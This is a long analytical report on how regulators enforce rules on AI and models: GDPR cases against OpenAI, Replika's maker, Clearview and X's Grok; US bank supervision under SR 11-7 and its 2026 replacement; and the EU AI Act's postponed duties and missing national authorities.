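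The Garante fined OpenAI in November 2024. According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), it charged OpenAI with training its models before identifying a legal basis, informing people poorly, failing to report the data breach and failing to run an information campaign that the 2023 order required. It also charged OpenAI under Articles 24 and 25 over the lack of age verification. That charge concerned a missing safeguard, but it was one of five, and none fell under Article 35.

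On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the authority in the country of a company's main European base normally handles cross-border cases. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that base on 15 February 2024, 20 days after the Garante had formally charged the company. The Garante sent Ireland its files on continuing breaches but kept those it considered complete. The court found no legal basis for this split. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. It did not need to examine OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal.

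A company could exploit this rule by opening an office in a country whose regulator it prefers, a concern PPC Land raises in *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. OpenAI's timeline only partly fits that concern. The company told the court that it had created its Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, before the temporary ban and ten months before the formal charges. Italy collected none of the fine. The court had suspended it in 2025 in return for a guarantee covering the full amount, and the judgment released OpenAI from that guarantee.

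Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summarizes the enforcement record in its subtitle as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". This omits Luka, the San Francisco company behind Replika, a chatbot that acts as a virtual friend or partner. The Garante blocked Replika's use of Italian data in February 2023, after press reports and its own tests pointed to risks for children, and fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. The charges resembled those against OpenAI: no legal basis at the time of the block, an inadequate privacy policy and no effective age verification. The Garante again brought the age-verification charge under Articles 24 and 25. Risk assessment played no part in the fine, but the Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka trained its model, in which it asked about the company's risk assessments.

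### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition search engine from billions of photographs it copied from the internet. Press reports in 2020 and complaints by individuals and campaign groups brought it to regulators' attention. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it was obeying the French order to stop. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024, bringing its EU fines to €95.7 million.

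These decisions mainly concerned the lack of a legal basis, the use of biometric data, and people's rights to be informed and to see their data. Because the authorities considered the company's whole database unlawful, it would have been odd for them to make impact assessment the main charge.

None of the four authorities is known to have collected any of the money. Clearview says that EU law doesn't apply to it because it has no offices or customers in the EU. Even a final fine can have no effect on a company without staff or assets in Europe. Clearview lost the right to appeal the Dutch decision because it didn't object in time, but it still didn't pay. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria, partly because the fines and bans had achieved so little. In Britain a tribunal overturned a £7.5 million fine in 2023, ruling that the regulator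 had no jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in 2025.

### Ireland and Grok

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises X, the social network where people use the chatbot Grok. In August 2024 the commission went to the High Court over X's use of European posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop using the disputed data, and the case ended without a fine. In April 2025 the commission opened an inquiry into the same kind of training, saying it would examine whether the processing was lawful and transparent.

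Risk assessment has a larger role in the next Irish inquiry. *Ireland launches data protection probe into Grok's deepfakes* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that a Paris non-profit found in January 2026 that Grok was creating sexualised images of real women and children. On 17 February, the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an inquiry under Articles 5, 6, 25 and 35, so it will examine whether X assessed the risks and built in protection, as well as whether the processing was lawful. This scrutiny came late, because the regulator began engaging with X only after media reports of the images.

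An older Irish inquiry would test Article 35 more directly. In September 2024 the Data Protection Commission (2024) began examining whether Google had carried out any required impact assessment before using Europeans' data to develop PaLM 2, a language model. The inquiry covers only that question, and no decision appears to be public.

Informal pressure works faster than fines. In November 2026, at the Irish regulator's request, X stopped training AI on information about third parties that its agent Grok Bot had gathered (EconoTimes, *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*). A fine would take far longer to collect, because a court must confirm Irish fines before they become payable. Ireland has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google to pay*, 2026).

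### How the cases began and ended

| Case | What prompted action | Main articles | Role of risk assessment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aena | Complaint by a non-profit and a passenger | 35 | Only charge | €10.04 million fine; Aena announced a court challenge |
| OpenAI | Press reports of a bug | 5, 6, 12, 13, 25, 33 | None | €15 million fine annulled |
| Luka | Press reports and the regulator's tests | 5, 6, 12, 13, 25 | None in the fine; part of a later inquiry | €5 million fine |
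| Clearview AI | Press reports and complaints | 6, 9, 12, 14, 15 | None | €95.7 million in EU fines, none known to be collected |
| Grok images | Media reports | 5, 6, 25, 35 | One of four grounds | Inquiry opened in February 2026 |

In all five cases, outsiders could see the product and object to it. No regulator began by asking companies for their assessments and checking their quality. Even Aena, which had told the AEPD about a high-risk project, faced a penalty only after someone complained.

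The regulators' first steps were often quick. The Garante restricted ChatGPT ten days after the bug, and the Irish regulator opened its inquiry into Grok's images within weeks of the first reports. Fines took much longer. Regulators fined OpenAI about 19 months after the bug, Luka 26 months after the block and Aena 31 months after the complaint. OpenAI changed its service within weeks in response to the emergency order, but the later fine led to no payment.

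Regulators lost in court more over their own powers and procedure than over the companies' conduct. The Court of Rome annulled OpenAI's fine because the wrong country's regulator had imposed it, and Luxembourg's court annulled Amazon's over fault and proportionality but upheld most of the findings of breach. These judgments therefore don't show that duties on legal basis or risk assessment are too vague to enforce. Aena's challenge should provide better evidence on that point if the court rules on what an adequate assessment must contain.

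### Automated decisions after SCHUFA

The right in Article 22 applies to purely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, such as the refusal of a loan. There are exceptions if a law authorises the decision, a contract requires it or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human review and contest the outcome. Fines for a breach fall under the higher ceiling of 4% of turnover.

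Regulators have nevertheless rarely used Article 22. One likely reason is the word "solely", because a company can argue that an employee took the final decision even if that employee almost always accepted the computer's answer. Responsibility is also often split between one company that calculates a score and another that acts on it, and people whose applications fail may never learn that software made the choice. In 2021 the Garante found that the food delivery company Foodinho had breached Article 22, but the decision also covered several other duties, including those in Articles 25 and 35.

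The Court of Justice of the European Union closed part of this gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had given a bank a low score for a woman who then failed to get a loan. SCHUFA told her the score and how scoring worked in general terms, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, Article 22 of the GDPR would not cover the agency, and the bank, which doesn't know how the score was calculated, couldn't explain it. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition on such decisions that applies even if nobody invokes it. Companies can still dispute how strongly a lender relied on a score.

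In February 2025 the same court decided what such a company must explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had used her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company could, for example, show how different data would have changed the outcome. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. Strictly speaking, the ruling strengthened the right to information in Article 15, which accompanies Article 22.

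The Austrian dispute also shows that an order may achieve little if no one enforces it. The data protection authority had ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its logic, and a court had found the company's explanation insufficient. The Vienna city administration, which was responsible for enforcing that judgment, refused because it thought the company had done enough, so the customer had to sue again.

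German regulators have fined companies for not properly explaining automated credit card rejections to applicants who asked. Berlin's authority fined a bank €300,000 in May 2023, before the SCHUFA ruling, and Hamburg's fined a financial company almost €500,000 in 2025.

### How often regulators act

These cases are known because they involved famous companies, large sums or new technology, and most come from Italy and Spain, so they are not a random sample. Aena's fine shows that a poor impact assessment can lead to a penalty, but not how likely that is.

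A selection of fines also misses cases in which a regulator got what it wanted before any fine. In June 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's Data Protection Commission said it had not seen an impact assessment. Bard launched a month later, and no fine followed. Such contacts seem to be common in Ireland. The commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes voluntary talks with technology companies from 2021 to 2025, in which the regulator tried to identify serious risks in AI products before launch. It reports a significant rise in such contacts over the period. But companies choose whether to take part, and the regulator is describing its own work. Without the companies' original plans, outsiders can't tell how many products became safer as a result.

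## How bank examiners enforce guidance on models

Companies can decline the private talks that Ireland's regulator holds about new AI products, but American banks must submit to examinations. From 2011 to 2026, federal examiners used their access to press banks on SR 11-7, a guide to testing and governing models, although the guide never had the force of law. Very little of this work became public, yet large banks set up whole departments to follow the guidance.

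### What SR 11-7 asked of banks

Suppose a bank with $50 billion in assets builds a model to estimate how likely an applicant for a personal loan is to default within a year. It plans to lend $2 billion based on those estimates. Under SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance letter, the developers should first state the model's purpose clearly. They should check that their data on past borrowers are accurate and relevant, test the model and its limits, and document it well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it works.

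The next step is validation, generally by independent staff. They first assess whether the design makes sense, for instance by asking why the developers left out applicants' existing debts. Once the model is in use, they monitor whether conditions have changed. If the bank starts lending online, its new customers may be much younger than the borrowers in the data used to build the model. Validators also compare predictions with results. If the model predicted that 300 out of 10,000 borrowers would default and 450 did, defaults were 50% higher than predicted. A bank that had set its tolerance at 20% should then adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model, and managers might restrict its use in the meantime.

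The guidance calls its central principle "effective challenge", meaning criticism by objective and informed people who can get a model changed. Effective challenge depends on their incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus rises with the volume of lending has the wrong incentive, and one the head of lending can overrule has too little influence. Without these conditions, a bank could produce a long validation report that leads to no changes.

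The remaining expectations concern the bank as a whole. Besides the annual reviews, it should keep an inventory of its models, including those under development and those it has recently retired. Board members should ensure that overall model risk is within their tolerance, and internal auditors should check that the whole system works. All this applies equally to models the bank buys from a vendor.

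### How examiners enforce guidance

The guidance drew its legal force from section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, which lets regulators act against a bank for an "unsafe or unsound practice", a term that Congress never defined. Some courts have relied on a description that John Horne, a federal regulator, gave Congress in 1966, according to a rule in the Federal Register (2026). Horne described conduct that is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudence and that could, if continued, lead to abnormal risk, loss or damage. SR 11-7 described prudent practice for models, so an examiner could treat a serious departure from it as a sign of unsafe practice.

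Examiners also see far more than most regulators do. The Federal Reserve has dedicated supervisory teams for each domestic bank with more than $100 billion in assets and for foreign banks operating in the United States, according to its inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG (2026)). These teams, which resemble the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, examine one bank at a time or compare several on the same subject in a "horizontal review". Smaller banks are usually examined every 12 to 18 months.

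An examiner who finds a weakness can issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA) or, if the weakness is more serious, a "matter requiring immediate attention" (MRIA). These supervisory findings go to the bank's directors, who must have the problem fixed, and the bank may not publish them. Examiners of national banks were already using the phrase "matter requiring attention" in 1951.

Examiners also grade each bank from 1 (best) to 5 under a system called CAMELS, named after its components: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. These grades are confidential too. A poor grade can raise the price of a bank's deposit insurance or block a merger, which may worry directors more than a fine. Weak control of models would normally count against the management grade.

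If a bank still doesn't act, regulators can publicly order it to stop an unsafe practice and repair the damage. They can also impose daily fines for reckless or knowing misconduct that meets further conditions, such as causing more than a minimal loss.

Most cases never get that far, and Becker's arithmetic helps explain why. Suppose that skipping the validation of the loan model would save the bank $1 million and that examiners have an 80% chance of noticing. If they notice, the bank must pay for the validation after all and spend another $500,000 on consultants and progress reports. Skipping validation would therefore cost $1.2 million on average, more than it saves, so the bank does better by validating the model even though it faces no fine. GDPR enforcement is almost the opposite, because the possible fines are enormous but detection and payment are uncertain.

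Banks have long complained that this system turns guidance into law without a public process. In response, the agencies wrote into their regulations in 2021 that guidance does not have the force of law and that examiners may not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it, though they may still cite it as an example of safe conduct. After that, an examiner could no longer write that a bank had violated SR 11-7 by skipping a validation, but could write that lending $2 billion on the basis of an untested model was unsafe. One commenter on the 2026 rule still argued that examiners' heavy use of findings had shifted decisions from public rulemaking to private supervision of individual banks.

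### The public traces

The best-known public case is the "London Whale", the nickname of a JPMorgan Chase trader in London whose unit lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. The unit used a value-at-risk model, which estimates the most a portfolio should lose on all but the worst few days. In January 2012 the bank adopted a new version that cut the estimate roughly in half. The bank's own investigation found that staff ran the model by copying figures between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made markets look less volatile than they were. The bank's model reviewers had noticed the manual process but approved the model.

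On 14 January 2013, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, ordered JPMorgan to repair its controls. The OCC found weaknesses in the bank's model risk management, valuation, auditing and oversight of the trading. In September, the OCC fined the bank $300 million and the Federal Reserve fined it $200 million, as part of settlements of about $920 million that also involved American and British securities regulators. The two bank regulators' fines equaled about 8% of the trading loss. Newspapers had been writing about the trader for nine months before the orders. Nobody can say whether the regulators would have issued a public order over the same faulty model if the trades had made money.

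The OCC's order of 30 January 2020 against M.Y. Safra Bank, a small New York savings bank, is weaker evidence of how examiners enforce the guidance. The bank had taken on customers dealing in digital currencies without adequate controls against money laundering, including its monitoring of suspicious activity, and the order imposed no fine. Banks often use models for such monitoring, and in 2021 the agencies published a separate statement on how model risk guidance applied to those models. But the law requires controls against money laundering, so the OCC could act without relying on guidance.

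Models came up more often in the Federal Reserve's annual stress tests. A binding rule required large banks to submit plans showing that they could survive a severe recession. The Federal Reserve could object to a plan if the bank's planning was unreliable, even if the bank had enough capital. A bank whose plan it rejected generally could not raise its dividends. In March 2014 the Federal Reserve objected to Citigroup's plan partly because the bank could not reliably project revenue and losses for some of its global operations. In June 2018 it objected to the plan of Deutsche Bank's American holding company, citing weak data and controls and poor methods of forecasting losses. In 2019 it stopped objecting to most banks' plans on such grounds.

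In these cases, regulators repeatedly focused on the guidance about validation, documented and reliable procedures, and data. None of the cases was mainly about a missing inventory, a late annual review or a board that had never set its tolerance for model risk. Banks may find those expectations easier to meet, or examiners may have dealt with failures in private.

After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review and some of its letters to the bank, disclosing examiners' findings that are rarely made public. The bank had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks. In 2022 its model had shown too much exposure to rising interest rates. Managers responded by changing an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits, which reduced the reported risk but not the actual risk. Examiners sent the bank a finding on interest-rate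 risk in November 2022, four months before it failed.

Supervisors had privately identified the weakness but did not get it fixed in time. This single case is a biased sample, because when a bank corrects its model after a similar letter, it doesn't fail and the letter stays secret.

### Counts of findings

No official count of findings about models appears to be public. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* gives totals by bank size and shows that the number of outstanding findings at community and regional banks fell in the first half of 2025. *IT risk is biggest category needing attention for US banks under $100bn* (Roland, 2026) reports a breakdown by subject, in which information technology and operational risk, including cybersecurity, made up the largest share of the most urgent findings at American banks with less than $100 billion in assets.

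Neither figure separates out models. Examiners might file a faulty loan model under credit risk and a vendor-hosted model under technology.

Researchers inside the system have access to more data. In *Parsing the Content of Bank Supervision* (2016), the economists Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hirtle and Lucca used the Federal Reserve's confidential database and found that the number of findings rose with a bank's size, especially among the largest and most complex banks. But even a full count of findings on models, like a count of GDPR fines, would not show whether a low number reflected good compliance or weak enforcement.

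### The new guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, issued as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the three parts of validation and effective challenge but loosens much of the rest.

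| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All that the Federal Reserve supervises, in proportion to size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex ones; simple arithmetic and software with fixed rules don't count |
| Review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and how it changes |
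| Validators | Generally have no part in building or using the model | Rigour matters more than their place in the organisation |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one | "Common industry practice" |
| Board of directors | Should ensure that model risk is within its tolerance | No stated role |

The new guidance focuses on material models, meaning those with a large effect on the business or an important purpose, such as meeting a regulatory requirement. A bank may need to do little more with models it considers immaterial than identify them and watch for changes that would make them material. A bank may also use a model before validating it, for example when the business need is urgent, as long as the bank pays closer attention to the model's limits and adds suitable controls.

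The tone changed just as much. The full text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, almost never uses the word "should". It describes what "sound practice involves" and leaves each bank to choose methods that suit its risks. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew two documents for examiners of national banks: the booklet on models in their handbook and a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. The 1997 guide would have covered the loan model in the example above.

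The agencies attribute the revision to fifteen years of supervisory experience and industry feedback, and to advances in modelling. They want effort to follow risk, so that a bank doesn't put as much work into a minor spreadsheet as into the model behind its mortgage lending. The aim is reasonable, and SR 11-7 already allowed for it to some extent, since it also treated materiality as important. Smaller banks still seem to have felt bound by the annual cycle. In 2025 the OCC clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate models every year.

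In its most quoted sentence, SR 26-2 states that it sets no "enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements" and that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to comply. Legally, this adds little to the 2021 rule, which a footnote to the sentence cites. Under the same footnote, regulators may still act, as before, on violations of law or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. How much of the guidance examiners can still enforce therefore depends on what counts as unsafe, which the agencies also changed.

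### Generative and agentic AI

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The agencies say they excluded these systems because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI are still covered. If the bank replaced its statistical loan model with a language model that reads applications and recommends a decision, the new model would fall outside the guidance, even though its errors would be harder to explain. The bank would have to decide on controls through its own risk management.

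American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticises the agencies for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI on their own. The agencies had promised to ask the public about banks' use of AI "in the near future", a plan the American Bankers Association welcomed (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues, however, in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to make sure AI systems operate safely.

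The OCC has since filled part of the gap. On 4 November 2026 it published a framework for examiners, announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows an executive order from that autumn, under which "super intelligence" covers what the government used to call artificial intelligence. The OCC (2026) lists sixteen areas for examiners to consider, including testing, human oversight, cybersecurity and independent challenge. It intends the framework mainly for generative and agentic systems.

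The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, however sophisticated the technology. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need more scrutiny than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This is arguably a better test than SR 26-2's, which excludes software that follows fixed rules.

But the framework lists subjects for examiners to look at without giving banks new duties. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework does not establish supervisory expectations for banks. The framework also covers only the banks that the OCC supervises.

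### A higher bar for findings

Four days after SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve raised the threshold for criticising banks. In *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Guynn and Williams (2026) told examiners not to let procedures and documentation distract them from material financial risks. The memo replaced a shorter version from October 2025. The OCC and the FDIC set similar limits in a rule published in September 2026, which took effect on 2 November. Crowell (2026) points out in *OCC and FDIC Redefine "Unsafe or Unsound Practices"* that the Federal Reserve didn't join that rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance.

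| Regulator | Needed for a finding based on safety | Needed for an action over an unsafe practice |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Significant probability of significant harm to the bank's finances, or actual significant harm | Abnormal probability of abnormal harm, or actual abnormal harm |
| OCC and FDIC | Imprudent conduct that could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm in foreseeable conditions, or already has | Imprudent conduct that is likely to cause material financial harm, or already has |

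The OCC and FDIC can also issue findings for substantive violations of banking law, and both agencies' standards cover material risks to the deposit insurance fund.

If 4.5% of borrowers default instead of the 3% the loan model predicted, the bank has an extra $30 million in bad loans on its $2 billion of lending. If it recovers a fifth of that, it loses an extra $24 million, which is about 0.5% of capital for a bank with $5 billion. The Federal Reserve gives two examples of harm that would clearly be significant: a loss that leaves the bank less than "well capitalised", and a large outflow of cash in a short time. The loss from the loan model is far too small to qualify as either. An examiner who discovered that nobody had validated the model could probably make only an "observation", which the bank could ignore.

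The other agencies' rule gives examiners more discretion at risky banks. The more complex or risky the bank, the lower the threshold for material harm, and examiners may look at a single business line.

Other instructions in the Federal Reserve's memo affect how examiners find and follow up problems. Examiners should generally rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that it has fixed a weakness, unless the auditors are ineffective or have not checked. They may not keep a finding open to see whether the fix lasts. For the largest banks, they need a senior official's approval for horizontal reviews, which can reveal that one bank tests its models much less thoroughly than others. They may not give the management grade more weight than the other grades in a bank's overall rating. A bank that reports its own serious weakness and promptly starts to fix it will normally receive only an observation.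 This change could encourage banks to report weaknesses that examiners would otherwise miss.

Supporters of the new approach argue, fairly, that examiners' time is limited and that a long list of minor findings can bury an important one. When the Federal Reserve (2025) released the first version of its principles, Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said the change sharpened the focus of supervision and did not narrow it. The OCC and FDIC believe their standard would have allowed examiners to act on Silicon Valley Bank, because a steep rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022. They also reject the claim that weak policies and procedures are an early sign of financial trouble, saying it is inconsistent with their experience, but they cite no data.

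Opponents reply that the new thresholds will often make examiners wait too long. In a speech released the same day as Bowman's comment, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that weaker supervision and a narrower definition of "unsafe and unsound" would make it harder to act before risks built up (Federal Reserve, 2025). In October 2026 the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap the limits because of growing risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

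Some commenters on the OCC and FDIC rule warned that a "likely" standard could prevent regulators from dealing with rare but very damaging events. Suppose a flaw in a trading model has a 2% chance each year of wiping out the bank's $5 billion in capital. The expected loss is $100 million a year, four times the shortfall on the loan model, but few people would call a 2% chance likely. The agencies kept the word and declined to attach a percentage to it. They required only that harm be more than "speculative or merely possible", whereas Horne's 1966 description had referred to possible consequences.

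Under the rule, a practice can also be unsafe if it is likely to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The agencies' example is a bank with no back-up source of cash, which may do well for years and then fail in a crisis. An examiner could make the same argument about the trading model. Whether it would succeed depends on how the agencies, and eventually the courts, interpret "material risk".

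### Withdrawal without legislation

Regulators have also applied the new approach to old findings. *Fed Moves to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws* (Bloomberg Tax, February 2026) reported that Federal Reserve examiners would review outstanding warnings and drop those that did not fit the new priorities. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the FDIC is reviewing two older types of finding and will convert each finding into an MRA or close it.

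The Federal Reserve later disclosed that it had closed or downgraded "a number of" findings but did not say how many, according to American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*. Findings had dropped substantially for banks of all sizes, and it is unclear how much of the drop came from the new policy. Better ratings don't show whether banks became safer, because the Federal Reserve had changed how it assigned them.

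None of these changes required a vote in Congress. The statute still lets regulators act against unsafe or unsound practices, as it did in 2011. Regulators used that power to make banks test their models, mostly without public penalties, and have now narrowed how they use it. Both developments are hard to see from the law or the list of fines alone.

The size of both effects is unknown. Large banks did build teams to validate their models, but better models also save them money, and stress tests gave them another reason to invest. A researcher would need the confidential findings and the banks' validation records from before and after the guidance to separate these causes. The same records would show whether banks are now cutting back. Withdrawing the guidance would have little effect on banks that keep validating every important model because their own managers want it, as some may, but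 others may spend less on validation until a model fails.

The new limits will also be easier to reverse at the Federal Reserve than at the OCC and FDIC. The Fed's limits are in a staff memo, which a new vice chair for supervision could replace as quickly as that memo replaced the previous one. The OCC and FDIC wrote theirs into regulation after a public consultation that drew 36 comments. A future head of either agency could publish stricter guidance on models in a day, but would need another rulemaking before examiners could again issue findings under the old, lower threshold.

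## AI Act duties that were postponed or left to national authorities

The EU postponed the largest part of its AI Act by passing another law, whereas American bank regulators loosened their demands without new legislation. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, delayed the duties on high-risk AI systems, the first of which were due to apply 25 days later. The rules on general-purpose models kept their original dates.

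A postponement is fairly direct evidence of legislators' priorities, because they have to choose which duties can wait. The lack of a national regulator is weaker evidence, since a government may be slow for reasons unrelated to AI. The effect on companies is much the same in both cases, because nobody checks what they do.

### The timetable

The Act's most detailed duties concern two kinds of high-risk system. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as ranking job applicants, grading exams, scoring borrowers and assessing asylum claims. Annex I lists product-safety laws and brings in AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices and lifts. Providers of both kinds must manage risks, use suitable data, document the system, make human oversight possible and keep the system accurate and secure. Before using certain Annex III systems, public bodies, banks and some other organisations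 must also assess how those systems could affect people's fundamental rights. This assessment is the Act's closest equivalent to the impact assessment in GDPR Article 35.

| Duties | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Staff training in AI ("AI literacy") | February 2025 | Unchanged, but a weaker duty |
| General-purpose models, including systemic-risk duties | August 2025 | Unchanged |
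| Transparency, such as labelling deepfakes | August 2026 | Mostly unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products in Annex I | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The transparency rules have one short extension. Providers of generative systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December that year to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output.

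### What the Omnibus changed

The delay is 16 months for the sensitive uses and 12 months for products, but some systems will be exempt for much longer. Under Article 111, a system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Suppose a company began selling software in October 2026 that ranks job applicants. Under the original timetable, the software would have had to comply from its first sale. Now the company can keep selling it after December 2027 without complying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Software changes often, so many of these exemptions may end quickly, but that depends on which updates count as significant.

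Legislators also weakened Article 4, which had applied for 17 months. It required companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff who work with AI. Companies now have to "take measures to support" AI literacy, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A company that offered its staff one short course could probably defend itself under the new wording, regardless of what they learned.

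Several smaller changes narrow the high-risk rules or make them cheaper to follow:

- AI used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.
- Machinery moves out of the Act's main high-risk regime. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by August 2028.
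- Providers that judge their Annex III system not to be high-risk must still register it, but with less information.
- Companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized now face the lower of the two maximum fines for most breaches, instead of the higher. This relief does not extend to the bans.

Organisations may also reuse parts of their GDPR impact assessment in the fundamental rights assessment. This saves work, but if the GDPR assessment is incomplete, as Aena's was, an organisation could copy its gaps into the new document.

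Other changes made the Act stricter, including a new ban on AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system made for this purpose, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards when such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. Someone who uses a system is liable only for using it to make such material. Parliament and the Council cited the spread of "nudification" apps as the reason for the ban. They adopted it about six months after the reports of Grok's sexualised images, and it took effect less than five months later.

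The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for many AI systems, including those whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model, as with most well-known chatbots, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect premises and impose fines, and it must answer a national authority's request for action within four months. National authorities remain responsible for most specialised AI tools and for AI in regulated products, policing, border control and finance. They also supervise most organisations that use AI made by others.

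### Standards, authorities and lobbying

The official reasons for the delay are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The Act requires, for example, an appropriate level of accuracy, and standards are supposed to turn such phrases into tests that a company can run. The European Parliament and Council said that keeping the August 2026 date without these standards would have greatly increased the cost of compliance.

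The second reason the law gives for postponing the duties is that many national authorities were missing. Governments had until August 2025 to appoint them, and many did not. Less than a year later the Council, which represents those same governments, approved the law.

Critics put more weight on pressure from industry. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks lobbying, has argued that large technology companies shaped the Commission's wider package of changes to digital law. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, also publicly asked for a two-year pause in the Act.

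Late standards explain the delay to the technical requirements well, but not the weaker literacy duty, since a company needs no technical standard to train its staff. For the literacy change, the legislators cite the experience of "stakeholders" and the burden on smaller firms, which is at least consistent with the critics' account. But the companies had also asked for the pause to cover general-purpose models, and those rules kept their dates. Lobbying probably affected the result without deciding all of it.

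The final vote is weak evidence of who wanted what. Parliament adopted a text on 16 June that negotiators had already agreed with the Council, and no other amendments passed, according to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026).

### How many countries have a regulator

Each member state needs at least two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems on sale or in use, and can demand documents, evaluate a system and impose fines. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that test some high-risk systems before sale. One market surveillance authority also serves as the country's single point of contact.

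A week before the 2 August 2025 deadline for appointing national authorities, most EU countries were behind schedule (*Who Oversees AI in the EU?*). That September, Ireland named 15 authorities and described itself as one of the few countries fully ready (Kroet, 2025, *Ireland appoints 15 authorities to check on businesses’ AI Act compliance*). By March 2026, the Commission's list of contact points had entries for 8 of the 27 countries (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*).

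The most detailed count comes from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. On 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, 9 countries had appointed both kinds of authority. Another 12 had appointed one, drafted a law or announced a plan, and 6 had appointed none: Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece. Of the EU's five most populous countries, only Italy had appointed both. Germany's cabinet had approved a bill in February, but both houses of parliament still had to pass it. France and Spain also had legislation pending, although Spain had set up a specialised AI agency in 2023. Poland's lower house had passed its bill six days before the count.

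These figures measure different things, so the increase from 8 to 9 does not show a trend. Two other accounts also conflict with the institute's. According to CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, the member states did comply with their duty to notify the Commission. This is probably because a government can send Brussels a list of existing agencies before its parliament has given them powers under the AI Act, which matter more than the list to a company under investigation. CMS itself describes Germany's main authority as appointed by a draft law.

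The other conflict concerns Denmark, which the institute counts as ready because a Danish law appointed three authorities from August 2025. A year later, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet named its national supervisor and that people had no Danish channel for complaints. The article was about the transparency rules that had just taken effect, which the earlier law may not have covered. If so, even some of the nine countries have a regulator for only part of the Act.

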